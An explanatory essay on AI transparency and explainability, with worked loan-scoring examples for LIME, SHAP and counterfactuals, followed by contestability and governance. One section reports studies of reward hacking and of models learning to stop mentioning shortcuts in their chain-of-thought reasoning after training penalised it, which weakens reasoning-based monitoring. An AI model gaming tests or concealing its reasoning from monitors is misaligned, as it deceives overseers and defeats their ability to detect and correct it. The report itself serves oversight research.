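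Hayes and colleagues narrow the purpose differently. They say a system has *moral* transparency when its audience can give an account of how it supports or conflicts with relevant values. Under their definition, unlike Leslie's, information that reveals a system to be unfair can make it morally transparent.

### Beyond the single decision

An organisation could explain every decision well and still keep important things hidden. Larsson and Heintz prefer the term transparency *in AI* to "algorithmic transparency", which they consider misleadingly narrow. They cite a report on algorithmic transparency that listed seven matters to address, only one of which was the algorithm. The others included the data, goals, outcomes and how people use the system.

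They say explanations of models leave out, among other things, the trade in personal data, which can make it hard to discover where a fact about someone came from. The applicant may know that a missed payment lowered her score by six points but not which company reported it. They also point out that automated results are personal and scattered, which makes it difficult for a supervisory agency to notice structural discrimination. A thousand refused applicants could each receive a clear and accurate letter, and none could tell from it that most of them came from the same few streets.

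In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish two almost opposite meanings of the word. People who call for transparency in AI ethics mostly want to see *into* a system, which the paper terms reflective transparency. Philosophers of technology also call a tool transparent when a skilled user sees *through* it and attends only to the task, which the paper terms transparency-in-use. A driver following Google Maps needs transparency-in-use on the motorway, so that she can look at the road and hardly think about the app. When she is planning her route, she may want to see into the app to find out why it prefers a particular road.

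The two can conflict. A loan officer whose screen shows a large, clear score of 42 can work quickly without thinking about the formula. The software is then highly transparent-in-use, and for that reason he may never ask whether the score suits the applicant. Andrada and colleagues warn that relying on such tools can bias people's actions in ways they do not notice.

They also divide reflective transparency into three kinds. Information transparency, the familiar kind, covers a system's algorithms and data. Material transparency covers its hardware, energy use and labour conditions. Transformational transparency covers how the system changes its users' own abilities, as when constant use of satellite navigation changes how well people find their way. A loan officer who has relied on scores for years might similarly become worse at reading a file. An explanation of an individual loan decision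 would not reveal this effect, though Hayes and colleagues' definition could cover it if someone chose the effect as the X.

### Why seeing is not enough

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, challenge the reasoning behind many calls for transparency. According to this reasoning, observing a system gives insight, insight gives the knowledge needed to govern it, and those responsible will then have to answer for it. They list ten limitations of this ideal, which undermine different steps in the reasoning.

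People can observe a system without understanding it. An organisation that has to disclose its records can print all of them, so that anyone looking for the damaging ones must search through hundreds of reams of paper. Engineers with full access to an image-recognition system have been unable to say exactly where its mistakes arose. Many systems also change as they take in new data, so even complete disclosure describes a system at only one moment.

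Other limits prevent people who understand a system from controlling it. Exposure works by shaming people, and some organisations are hard to shame. Companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood demands for transparency. The ideal of transparency also puts a heavy burden on individuals, who have to find the information and work out what it means. If bad practices continue after everyone knows about them, the main result may be cynicism.

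Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should hold a system to account by looking *across* it rather than inside it. They use "system" to mean the code and data together with the people, institutions and habits around them. The lender's system would therefore include the officer who never departs from the score, the bureau that is slow to correct its records and the lack of anyone to appeal to, none of which appears in the formula.

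Part of Ananny and Crawford's case rests on the philosophical view that truth about a system comes from its relations and not from revealing what is inside it. That view is open to dispute, since looking inside the lender's formula reveals a true and useful fact, that a missed payment subtracts six points. The practical limitations do not depend on this view, and they do not show that looking inside is pointless. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, though they think that seeing the code is never enough.

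Their objections affect some definitions more than others. The mountain of paper is a problem for anyone who equates transparency with disclosure, but not for Hayes and colleagues, who would say there was no transparency to begin with because the information was neither accessible nor relevant. The objections about power apply to every definition. An applicant can understand her refusal completely and still have nobody who must listen to her, like the SCHUFA complainant whose request for a review changed nothing. Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom?*, similarly conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Even an audience may not be enough. Ananny and Crawford borrow a distinction between soft accountability, where an organisation has to answer for what it did, and hard accountability, where others can also punish it or demand compensation. Transparency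 can support either kind, but the power to punish has to come from elsewhere, such as a court.

### Four test cases

The table shows how five of the definitions differ when applied to four cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since their authors did not discuss every case.

| Case | Openness about the system | Explainability | Transparency, per Leslie | Explicability, per Floridi and Cowls | Transparency, per Hayes and colleagues |
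|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lender publishes code and weights that nobody can interpret | Partly | No | No | No | No for the applicant, yes for an auditor running certain tests |
| A lender clearly explains an unjust rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if someone answers for the rule | Yes, for judging the rule |
| A hospital uses an accurate, well-tested detector that nobody can explain | Yes, if it publishes the tests | No | No | Accountability only | Yes for judging safety, no for questioning a result |
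| A refusal letter states that "AI was used" and gives no reasons | Barely | No | No | No | Only for finding out that AI was involved |

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned from data. Publishing them is disclosure, but it gives a loan applicant no reasons for the decision. The weights are still useful to an auditor, even if she doesn't know what any of them means. She could run the model on thousands of pairs of invented applicants who differ only in how long they have lived at their address, and count how often the decision changes. She could also check that the lender uses the same model for everyone.

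The lender that openly takes ten points off anyone born abroad explains its rule clearly, but the rule is unjust. It passes every test except Leslie's. Hayes and colleagues would call it transparent because people can see exactly how the rule conflicts with fairness. Turilli and Floridi would consider the disclosure enabling because it gives critics the information they need to hold the lender to account.

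The disagreement over the medical detector is about more than terminology. Suppose that careful trials show the detector finding 94 of every 100 cancers, while specialists find 88. Those figures help a patient decide whether to rely on it, but they do not help her doctor understand why it flagged her scan, or whether it might be reacting to a mark left by the scanner.

Hayes and colleagues hold that designers need not make an algorithm transparent if someone can show that it will do no harm where it is used. By that standard, the trials may be enough. But they also say that their approach counts against opaque algorithms in high-risk settings, and cancer diagnosis is surely one, so their position is less clear than it first appears. Cheon reaches a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. He argues that a hospital may justifiably put accuracy before explicability when a wrong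 diagnosis has severe consequences and the people affected accept the trade-off. In his view, the hospital still has a duty to explain, but a more important consideration outweighs it.

Cheon's description is better. The hospital is still missing something, because it plainly has a reason to switch to an equally accurate detector that doctors could understand. Trials show how a detector performs under trial conditions, and Leslie warns that a team that cannot interpret its model may be unable to tell how and why things go wrong. Leslie's definition is right to include that loss, but "not transparent" poorly describes a hospital that has published everything it knows. His strictest advice, to avoid models that are too opaque for anyone to check for discrimination, is aimed at systems that process social or demographic data, so it mostly would not apply to a detector that reads only scans.

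*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) counts telling people that AI is being used, and in what role, as one facet of transparency, which it calls visibility. Such a notice can matter because people cannot question a decision they do not know about. Hayes and colleagues recall how the American retailer Target used an algorithm to infer from a teenage girl's purchases that she was pregnant, then sent baby coupons to her home, which revealed the pregnancy to her father. A notice would at least have alerted her that the company was drawing such conclusions. The loan applicant who reads "AI was used" knows to ask for a person to look at her case, but she still does not know whether to bring her payslips, her tenancy agreement or a letter from her bank about the missed payment.

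## Ways of explaining a model's output, and where they fail

A lender that wants to tell the refused applicant more than "AI was used" has to get reasons out of its model. A clerk could work them out by hand from the loan formula, but for a black-box model the lender needs a separate method to produce them, and different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

### Four levels of explanation

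Leslie matches his four aspects of human reasoning with four levels of explanation. A formal explanation sets out the calculation. A semantic explanation describes what each part of the calculation contributes to the result. A social explanation relates the result to ordinary life, such as what it means to miss a payment, and a moral explanation gives reasons to think the result is right. The later levels depend on the earlier ones. The lender can't discuss whether the missed payment should have counted until someone has established that it did count, and by how much.

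Every model has a formal explanation, which Leslie calls the "mathematical glass box", because engineers could always print out its calculation. The printout for the loan would be one line. For a large neural network it would fill many volumes, and the applicant could check every multiplication without finding out how the missed payment affected the result. The network's first layer combines the number for the missed payment with those for her income and address, and each later layer combines the results again, so no single line of the printout subtracts six points for the missed payment.

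The best-known technical methods try to supply the semantic level. The social and moral levels still need people who know the setting.

### What makes a model easy to follow

A simple model needs no extra method to explain its output, because its parts have a clear meaning. Leslie names three properties that make this possible, and the loan formula has all three.

The model is linear, so a given change in an input always has the same effect. Another thousand in income adds 0.8 points whether the applicant earns 15 thousand or 150 thousand. It is also monotonic, meaning that the direction of an effect never reverses, so a further missed payment can never raise a score. A model can be monotonic without being linear. SCHUFA's points for time at an address, for example, rise in uneven steps but never fall. Leslie points out that monotonicity protects a reasonable expectation. If two job candidates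 differ only in their exam results, the one with the lower mark should not be chosen over the other.

The last property is low complexity. The formula has three inputs, and none of them changes the effect of another. A linear formula can still be too complex to understand. Leslie imagines one with ten thousand inputs that no one could grasp as a whole, even though each weight is easy to understand. SCHUFA probably helped consumers as much by cutting the number of criteria as by switching to points.

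Models without these properties are black boxes. Leslie's examples include neural networks and random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. In such models, the effect of one input depends on the values of many others, so there is no general answer to how a missed payment affects the output.

### The case for using simple models from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people who make serious decisions about others should mostly avoid the problem by building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

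Rudin first argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured, meaning that each input is a meaningful fact such as an income or an age. Many people assume instead that a more complex model must be more accurate. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes predict rearrest equally well.

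Using so many factors also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype one answer in a hundred, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error, and neither the judge nor the defendant can easily tell whether it affected the score.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely accurate. If a simpler model built to explain the black box matched it on every input, the organisation could use the simpler model instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even an explanation that matched every output could give the wrong reasons for them. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the American data. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions with a rule about race that the first model never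 applied.

Rudin also proposed a rule, described in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The paper predicts that under such a rule organisations would rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, since a lender can hardly prove that nobody will ever find a good simple model. A weaker, workable version would require the lender to make a serious attempt at a simple model and publish how it compared with the black box.

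Some tasks need complex models. Leslie writes of an "interpretability wall" that developers hit with images, speech and video. Unlike a missed payment, a single dot in a scan means nothing on its own, and a system may have to combine hundreds of thousands of them. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. She is doubtful about explaining them afterwards with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output but don't show how the network used those parts. In one of her examples, the map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

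The reply therefore helps the hospital with its cancer detector much more than it helps the lender. The lender's records are the kind of structured data Rudin has in mind, so the lender should have to explain why it needs a black box. Its reason may have little to do with accuracy. Rudin observes that a company can sell the predictions of a secret model but has no obvious way to make money from three rules that fit on a card.

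### LIME: a simple model around one person

Lenders and others use black boxes anyway, so researchers have developed post-hoc methods, which explain a model's output without looking inside the model. An engineer changes the inputs and observes how the output changes. The loan formula is a useful test of these methods because its right answer is easy to see.

A slightly harder formula tests them better. Suppose it subtracts another 10 points from anyone who earns less than 35 thousand *and* has lived at the same address for less than three years. The applicant meets both conditions, so she now scores 32. The average applicant, who earns 40 thousand, has 0.5 missed payments and has lived at the same address for five years, meets neither condition and still scores 59.

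LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a small linear formula that imitates the black box near one person. Leslie describes the procedure, which for the applicant would go like this:

1. Create many altered copies of her application, with slightly different incomes, missed payments and times at the address.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record the scores.
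3. Give more weight to the copies that resemble her most.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, and present its weights as the explanation.

With the original loan formula, LIME recovers the right weights (0.8, −6 and 2). With the harder one, the answer depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant. Suppose her address stays at two years, only her income varies and, for simplicity, every copy counts equally. If the incomes run from 26 to 34 thousand, every copy gets the penalty, and LIME reports 0.8 points per thousand. If they run from 20 to 40 thousand, some copies do not get the penalty, and LIME reports about 1.4 points per thousand. Neither figure shows that a raise from 34 to 35 thousand would bring her almost 11 points, which is the most useful fact for her to know.

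Leslie reports that there is no settled way to define this neighbourhood, and that small changes in its size can greatly change the explanation. LIME's inventors later proposed Anchors, which looks for a rule instead of a line. An anchor might be "anyone who earns under 35 thousand and moved within the past three years is refused, almost regardless of anything else about them". This suits the harder formula better because it states the two conditions together.

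### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations) is a form of feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. It bases the shares on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

The method starts from a comparison person and turns that person into the applicant one input at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because the order of the steps can matter, it averages the changes over all possible orders. With the original loan formula the order makes no difference, and the three steps from the average applicant are simple:

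- Lowering income from 40 to 30 thousand takes off 8 points.
- Raising missed payments from 0.5 to 1 takes off 3.
- Reducing the time at the address from five years to two takes off 6.

Together they account for the whole difference, since 59 − 8 − 3 − 6 = 42.

In the harder formula, the order of the changes matters. If income changes first, the penalty doesn't apply until the address changes too, because the address is still five years old. The change of address then appears to account for the full 10 points. If the address changes first, the penalty applies only once income falls. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so SHAP assigns half of the penalty to income and half to the address. The attributions become −13 for income, −3 for the missed payment and −11 for the address, which add up to the drop from 59 to 32.

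The division is fair, since neither condition causes the penalty without the other. But it doesn't show the applicant how much she would gain by changing one of them. SHAP attributes 13 points to her income, but if she earned 40 thousand she would gain 18, with 8 coming from income itself and the rest from removing the penalty. Five years at the address would gain her 16 points, though SHAP attributes only 11 to it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists such interactions between inputs as one of the main limits on what people can conclude from SHAP.

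The attributions also depend on the comparison person, called the baseline. The table uses the original formula and changes nothing but the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payment | Address | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every input | 20 | +24 | −6 | +4 | 42 |
| The average applicant | 59 | −8 | −3 | −6 | 42 |
| A typical applicant under 25 (25 thousand, no missed payments, one year) | 42 | +4 | −6 | +2 | 42 |

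Every row is correct. The lender told the applicant in its letter that her income "counted in your favour", which is true relative to a baseline of zero income. Compared with the average applicant, her income lowered her score by 8 points. She would probably want to know why the lender refused her but accepted others, which requires comparing her with people it accepted. A lender that wanted to sound encouraging could use the zero baseline without disclosing that it had chosen one.

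The calculation is harder for real models. Three inputs give 8 combinations of changed and unchanged values, but fifteen give 32,768, so software usually estimates the result. The software also needs a way to leave an input out. Leslie explains that SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent of one another. If the model also used age, SHAP might combine the age of a 22-year-old applicant with someone else's thirty years at the same address. No such person can exist, and the training data may have contained nothing similar, but the model's score for this person still goes into the explanation.

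### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, rather than explaining the score. Software usually finds one by searching for the application most similar to the real one that gets the opposite result. For the loan applicant, either ten thousand more in income or four more years at her address would have been enough alone. Clearing the missed payment would have worked only if she had also stayed at her address one more year.

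Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations take little computation, work with any model and do not require anyone to examine its inner workings. People also find them easy to follow, since they learn as children, between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about what might have been.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "similar". To judge whether ten thousand in income is a smaller change than four years at an address, the software has to put money and time on a common scale. A common approach is to measure each change against how much people typically vary. If incomes typically vary by 20 thousand and times at an address by five years, the income change is smaller, but if times at an address vary by ten years, the address change is smaller. The applicant would get different advice because of a setting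 she never sees. Leslie adds that a model with many inputs may have so many possible counterfactuals that any selection looks arbitrary.

Counterfactuals can also be true and still leave out a great deal. Under the harder formula, the applicant is 18 points short instead of 8, but the same two changes still bring her to exactly 50 because either one also removes the penalty. The lender could send her the same letter under both formulas, and she would not learn about the penalty.

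Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account who learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in the account. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34, when she expects to earn $55,000. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would not hurt her application. These assumptions are safe for the loan formula but may be false for a random forest, and she cannot tell which kind of model the bank uses.

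As a remedy, they propose an explanation card, which sets out in plain words how far someone can rely on the explanation. The card they built for a decision tree trained on German credit data includes advice to an applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It also includes warnings that this will work only if she does not open a current account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result. The warnings make the advice more honest and reveal a rule that most people would want to question. But the provider has to work out the guarantees for each explanation, and there may be few for a very complex model.

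### Unstable and conflicting answers

An explanation is unstable if it changes a lot when the person or the model changes only slightly. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a hundred pounds could then receive quite different reasons for the same refusal. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on several qualities in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. For stability, they gave LIME, Anchors and the counterfactual method DiCE the lowest mark, 1, and SHAP a 4. The first three methods involve some randomness, so a second run on the same person can produce a different explanation.

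SHAP's mark may be too high. The ratings are judgements from earlier research, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that they are meaningful only relative to the other methods compared. Leslie had already written that SHAP can become unreliable after minimal changes to the model. Günther and colleagues cite their own 2025 proof that attributions for a single decision are informative only if the model is simple enough. With a complex model, SHAP values can be unstable even if the inputs do not interact. A 2023 post on a statistics blog makes the same complaint in its title, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*.

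The methods can also contradict one another even when none of them is wrong. With the original loan formula, for example, they give different accounts of how much the missed payment mattered. LIME's weights show the effect of one more missed payment, and this ranks first, at 6 points per payment, if the engineers leave the units as they are. SHAP's attributions measure the applicant's distance from the average applicant, and the missed payment ranks last, at 3 points out of 17. The two single-change counterfactuals show what would have reversed the refusal, and neither mentions the missed payment. An applicant who reads only "the missed payment was the least important factor" does not know which of these things the lender measured.

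A loan applicant doesn't choose how the decision is explained to her. Machine Learning for Science (2022), a German research blog, points out that developers are free to pick both the explanation method and the details of the model, so a plausible explanation may protect the decision from challenge. A dishonest lender could even use that freedom to hide bias. An engineer debugging her own model can run several methods and investigate where they disagree, but the applicant sees only the one explanation in her letter.

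### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

People often ask for an explanation because they suspect a mistake. Huang and Grote distinguish this from wanting to do better next time. Advice on how a refused loan applicant could succeed in future, which researchers call *recourse*, leaves the refusal unchallenged. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs grounds for demanding that the lender revoke it.

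In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine whether the popular methods can provide such grounds. They judge a decision by the lender's own standards and distinguish two ways it can be wrong. A refusal is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is *epistemically* incorrect if people with her characteristics repay often enough to meet the lender's threshold and the model has misjudged the odds. The invented lender breaks even when 12 borrowers in 100 default. If the true default rate for people like the applicant is 10 in 100, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If the rate is 16 in 100, the refusal is epistemically correct but still normatively incorrect for the 84 who would have repaid.

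An explanation cannot establish either kind of error without some idea of how the model should behave. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore combine each method with a common rule of thumb and assume, for the sake of argument, that the rule is right.

Counterfactuals can be combined with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose a black box refuses the applicant at an income of 30,000 but would accept her at 30,100. If the rule applies, one of those decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The lender may have been wrong to refuse her, or it could just as well have been right and should also refuse a similar applicant earning 30,100.

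A LIME explanation can conflict with the rule that a favourable change should never make things worse. If LIME shows that a higher income lowers the score of people like the applicant, and its linear approximation fits the model closely enough, then the model's estimates must be wrong for some people like her. They may still be accurate for her, or the errors may be too small to affect any decision. An anchor can conflict with the rule that certain facts are reason enough to approve a loan, but this proves only that the model's decision is wrong in some similar case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove what each combination of explanation and rule can establish, and give counterexamples in which the challenged decision is correct.

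They call this "somewhere contestability", and it is weak evidence because most models make errors somewhere. The rules of thumb can also be wrong. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income can come from irregular self-employment, which makes repayment less likely.

The proofs cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Freiesleben and colleagues assess Shapley values only in a footnote, where they argue that one counterfactual version would do no better because it relies on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant. They expect their conclusion to hold for other methods but have not proved it.

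They then identify three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. The first is disagreement among equally accurate models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices would have produced a different model with the same overall accuracy. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them approve the applicant. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her. If the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that that model's decision was wrong is at least 30%, and she could reasonably ask the lender to reconsider.

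The second kind is a wrong input. If a clerk typed her figure as 30 thousand instead of 40 thousand, she needs to see the recorded figure and show that the correct one would have changed the result. The third is relevant information that the model never had, such as her savings or a letter from her bank confirming that the failed direct debit was not her fault.

In practice, however, a counterfactual can expose a wrong input by luck. If the lender writes that it would have approved an income of 40,000, an applicant who earns exactly that will see that something is wrong. If it writes that she needed four more years at her address, the explanation won't reveal the clerk's mistake. Huang and Grote therefore call counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in data, and suggest letting people test a limited number of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues independently recommend much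 the same, and would also show people the data the lender used. Both proposals would place some burden on the lender, and repeated queries may reveal parts of a model it wants to keep secret, but they would help the applicant more than a better-written version of the explanation she already has.

None of this evidence would satisfy the consumer in Hesse who asked what his flat had to do with his finances, because he was objecting to the lender's standards, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately take as given.

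### When a language model writes its own reasons

A lender could also give the applicant's file to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask for a decision. Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning in plain English before they answer. This reasoning could replace LIME or SHAP as an explanation only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually drove the answer, and fluent text can be convincing even when it is not faithful.

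The lender could test for this by submitting the same file twice, changing only the applicant's country of birth. If the model approves one version and refuses the other, but cites only income and missed payments in both cases, its written reasoning has left out the fact that made the difference.

Training can make this worse. Developers reward outputs that score well, and a model sometimes learns a shortcut to the reward, such as making software pass its tests without fixing the fault. Developers often catch this behaviour, called reward hacking, by reading the model's reasoning, which may describe the shortcut openly. If training also penalises reasoning that mentions the shortcut, the model can learn to stop mentioning it while still taking it.

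Google found signs of this in its own work. In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the training run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

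If shortcuts as a whole rose by the same 26%, the number of silent ones grew even more than their share did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving, because the number of shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80.

Google found that in a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is the best reason to blame the penalty rather than training in general. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any model Google released, and it concerns shortcuts in training tasks, not decisions about people.

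Other companies have made similar mistakes, with less clear results. OpenAI disclosed that the automated graders that set the reward for some recent models could see the models' reasoning during training. It concluded that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring the models. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT stands for "chain of thought" and RL for "reinforcement learning", or training by reward). Anthropic reported exposing about 8% of the reasoning to the reward when it trained Claude Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. The OpenAI and Google findings are compatible, because a grader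 that can see the reasoning does not necessarily punish what it finds there. The damage from such an accident probably depends on what the reward penalised and for how long.

A model may also be able to adjust its reasoning on request. Cheng notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Readers can infer less from what the reasoning leaves out when a model has more of this control.

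Written reasoning is still worth reading. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. If a language model writes that it marked the applicant down for being born abroad, the lender should investigate. If it writes only about her income, the lender has learned much less, and needs to test whether changing the other facts in her file changes the decision. The lender would have to run each version many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently.

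## What leaders and project teams must be able to explain

Somebody has to order tests like these, pay for them and keep the results. When the refused applicant asks the lender for reasons, she will probably reach an employee who did not build the model or choose the cut-off and has never seen a test report. Whether he can answer her depends on what his managers arranged before she applied.

Leslie expects everyone who builds or runs an AI system for the public sector to follow Civil Service values, such as honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and calls these people "fiduciaries of the public interest". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before their own. A private lender's managers owe the public no such general duty, but they would need much the same arrangements to answer the applicant.

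### Who does what, and where they record it

Leslie's governance framework is a plan of the whole project that shows who takes part in each check, at which stage it happens, when someone has to follow it up and how the team records it. Suppose the lender wants to be sure that time at an address does not stand in for age. Its plan might have an analyst run the check before anyone trains the model, and the product manager sign it off. They would repeat it every six months and after any change to the formula, each time recording the date, the data and the result. If the plan didn't give a name and a date, the lender could easily put off the check until after the launch, when dropping time at an address would mean rebuilding the formula.

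Leslie advises teams to find out what explanations people in the field already expect, and how accurate and understandable the current system is before they replace it. A team that still wants a black-box model should first write a plan for explaining the model's results to staff and the people affected. The effort should match the stakes, so a spam filter needs much less planning than software that looks for cancer in blood samples.

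The records go into a single digital *process log*, together with the data from building and testing the model. An auditor can then trace a decision back through the project, and the team can control who sees which parts. The applicant might see a short summary, while her debt adviser sees the error rates and a regulator sees the repayment records. Leslie wants every explanation of a decision to include or link to the public part of the log. An applicant who reads that recent movers fell behind on repayments more often could then look up the size of the difference.

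Under this arrangement, the people who decide who may see a log entry may be the same people it would embarrass. A lender could accurately log a worrying test result but show it only to its own staff. To catch this, an outside auditor would need to compare the whole log with the public part.

British public bodies have a standard format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for telling the public about their algorithmic tools. Each record describes what a tool does, why the organisation uses it and who is responsible for it. Journalists and campaigners can use the records to find out that a tool exists. But a record covers the tool in general, so a benefits claimant cannot learn from it what affected the decision in her own case.

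### Delivering the explanation

Leslie plans how to deliver explanations around five roles, using an imaginary system that predicts risk as the example. The decision subject may know little about the technology. The subject's advocate, such as a lawyer or a care worker, knows the field and looks after the subject's interests. The implementer uses the prediction to reach a decision. A system operator keeps the software running and answers technical questions, and a delivery manager oversees the work and deals with problems.

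The most important relationship is between the decision subject and the implementer, who should be ready to answer her questions and justify his decision. To do that, he needs the operator's help. Suppose a loan officer notices that people who have returned from working abroad all get low scores. The operator may be able to see that the software records them as having spent no time at any address. Neither would have found the fault alone, because the officer can't see inside the software and the operator never meets the applicants. Leslie therefore wants implementers and operators to talk often about actual problems, without professional jargon.

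The basic explanation has to suit the most disadvantaged people, so a team should ask how those people's education, culture and circumstances affect what they can understand. Otherwise, the people who needed the least help will be the best able to challenge a decision. Leslie suggests a plain-language glossary, charts, and trials with people who know neither the technology nor the field.

The explanation should also make clear how reliable the result is. Besides margins of error, Leslie asks for the system's performance measures and the standard the team used to decide that they were good enough. He warns particularly about scores that sort people into numbered bands. Suppose a child-protection system puts families into ten bands. Two families in band 9 might have predicted risks of 30% and 55%, while families in bands 1 and 4 have risks of 2% and 12%. A social worker who sees only the bands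 would think the two families in band 9 were closer in risk than the other two, when they are much further apart. Leslie therefore wants the explanation to give the probabilities as well.

In his standard warning, Leslie tells implementers that the results describe populations and not the individual, and that they should not treat the prediction as their only evidence or let it replace their own judgement. A notice that appears on every case is weak protection by itself, since people soon stop reading it. Leslie also wants managers to find out whether their staff tend to trust the software too much or too little, then train them and present the results accordingly. An experienced officer who ignores every score needs to see evidence that the software works, while someone who always follows the scores needs to see cases it got wrong.

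### From human choices to numbers and back

The translation rule sets how much implementers have to explain. It follows from what Leslie calls the content lifecycle: designers translate human purposes into a system, the software processes numbers, and someone has to translate the result back for the person it affects. When a loan officer made up his own rule, a customer could ask him about the rule and how he applied it. With software, one group designs the rule and another applies it, often years later and in a different organisation. The second group can explain only the choices it knows the first group made.

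In Leslie's example of child social care, the designers want to predict whether a child is safe. They can't measure that directly, so they may choose a substitute that appears in the records, such as whether the authorities removed the child from home within a certain time. A high score then means that the authorities often removed children with similar records, which is not quite the same as this child being in danger. If the authorities were quicker to remove children from poor families, the scores will repeat that pattern. A social worker who thinks the software predicts harm will misread the scores and pass the mistake on to the parents.

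The inputs can also mislead the social worker. A mental health record could mean that a mother is in crisis, or that she asked for help early and recovered. The social worker then has to weigh the designers' aims, which may conflict. They may have wanted to protect children, treat parents fairly, keep families together where possible and save time in an overloaded service. Leslie expects her to compare these aims with the result and with her own moral view, and admits that the burden is "immense". An authority that gives her twenty minutes for each case leaves her too little time to do this.

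The cancer software needs a different kind of explanation. Its scans carry little social meaning, but its designers also made ethical choices about patients' safety and equal access to care. The doctor therefore needs evidence that the software is safe and that it gives the same answer when a scan is repeated or done on another machine. Someone also decided how suspicious a spot must look before the software flags it. This ethical choice is easy to overlook, but it affects how many cancers the software misses and how many healthy people have an unnecessary biopsy.

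According to the rule, what teams must translate out is "directly proportional" to what designers translated in. Nobody can measure either amount, so the rule is more useful as a checklist. For each choice that went into the system, the team can write down who made it, why, and who will explain it to the people it affects.

### Six explanations for a rejected candidate

The 2020 guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute turns these duties into six types of explanation. Leslie and Briggs illustrate them with a company that receives hundreds of applications for each job and wants software to decide whom to interview. The software could use candidates' years of experience, previous job titles, skills, degrees, salary preferences, keywords in their written answers and whether someone inside the company had referred them. The application form also collects gender, race and ethnicity. The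 company plans to train the software on more than 6,000 applications from the past five years, although its application process changed during that time. The software's decision would feed into an automatic email, which a hiring manager could personalise.

The workbook leaves the email for its readers to think about. The table contains a draft for an invented candidate, one of 600 people competing for 60 interviews.

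| Type of explanation | What the company could tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | You ranked 84th and we invited the top 60. The main reasons were that you have three years of relevant experience, while most people we invited had about seven, and that two of your five listed skills matched the job. |
| Responsibility | Software made this decision, and our head of recruitment is responsible for it. If you ask for a review, a recruiter will read your whole application and reply within ten working days. |
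| Data | We used your CV and your answers about skills. These are the jobs and dates that the software read from your CV. We did not use your salary preference, gender, race or ethnicity. |
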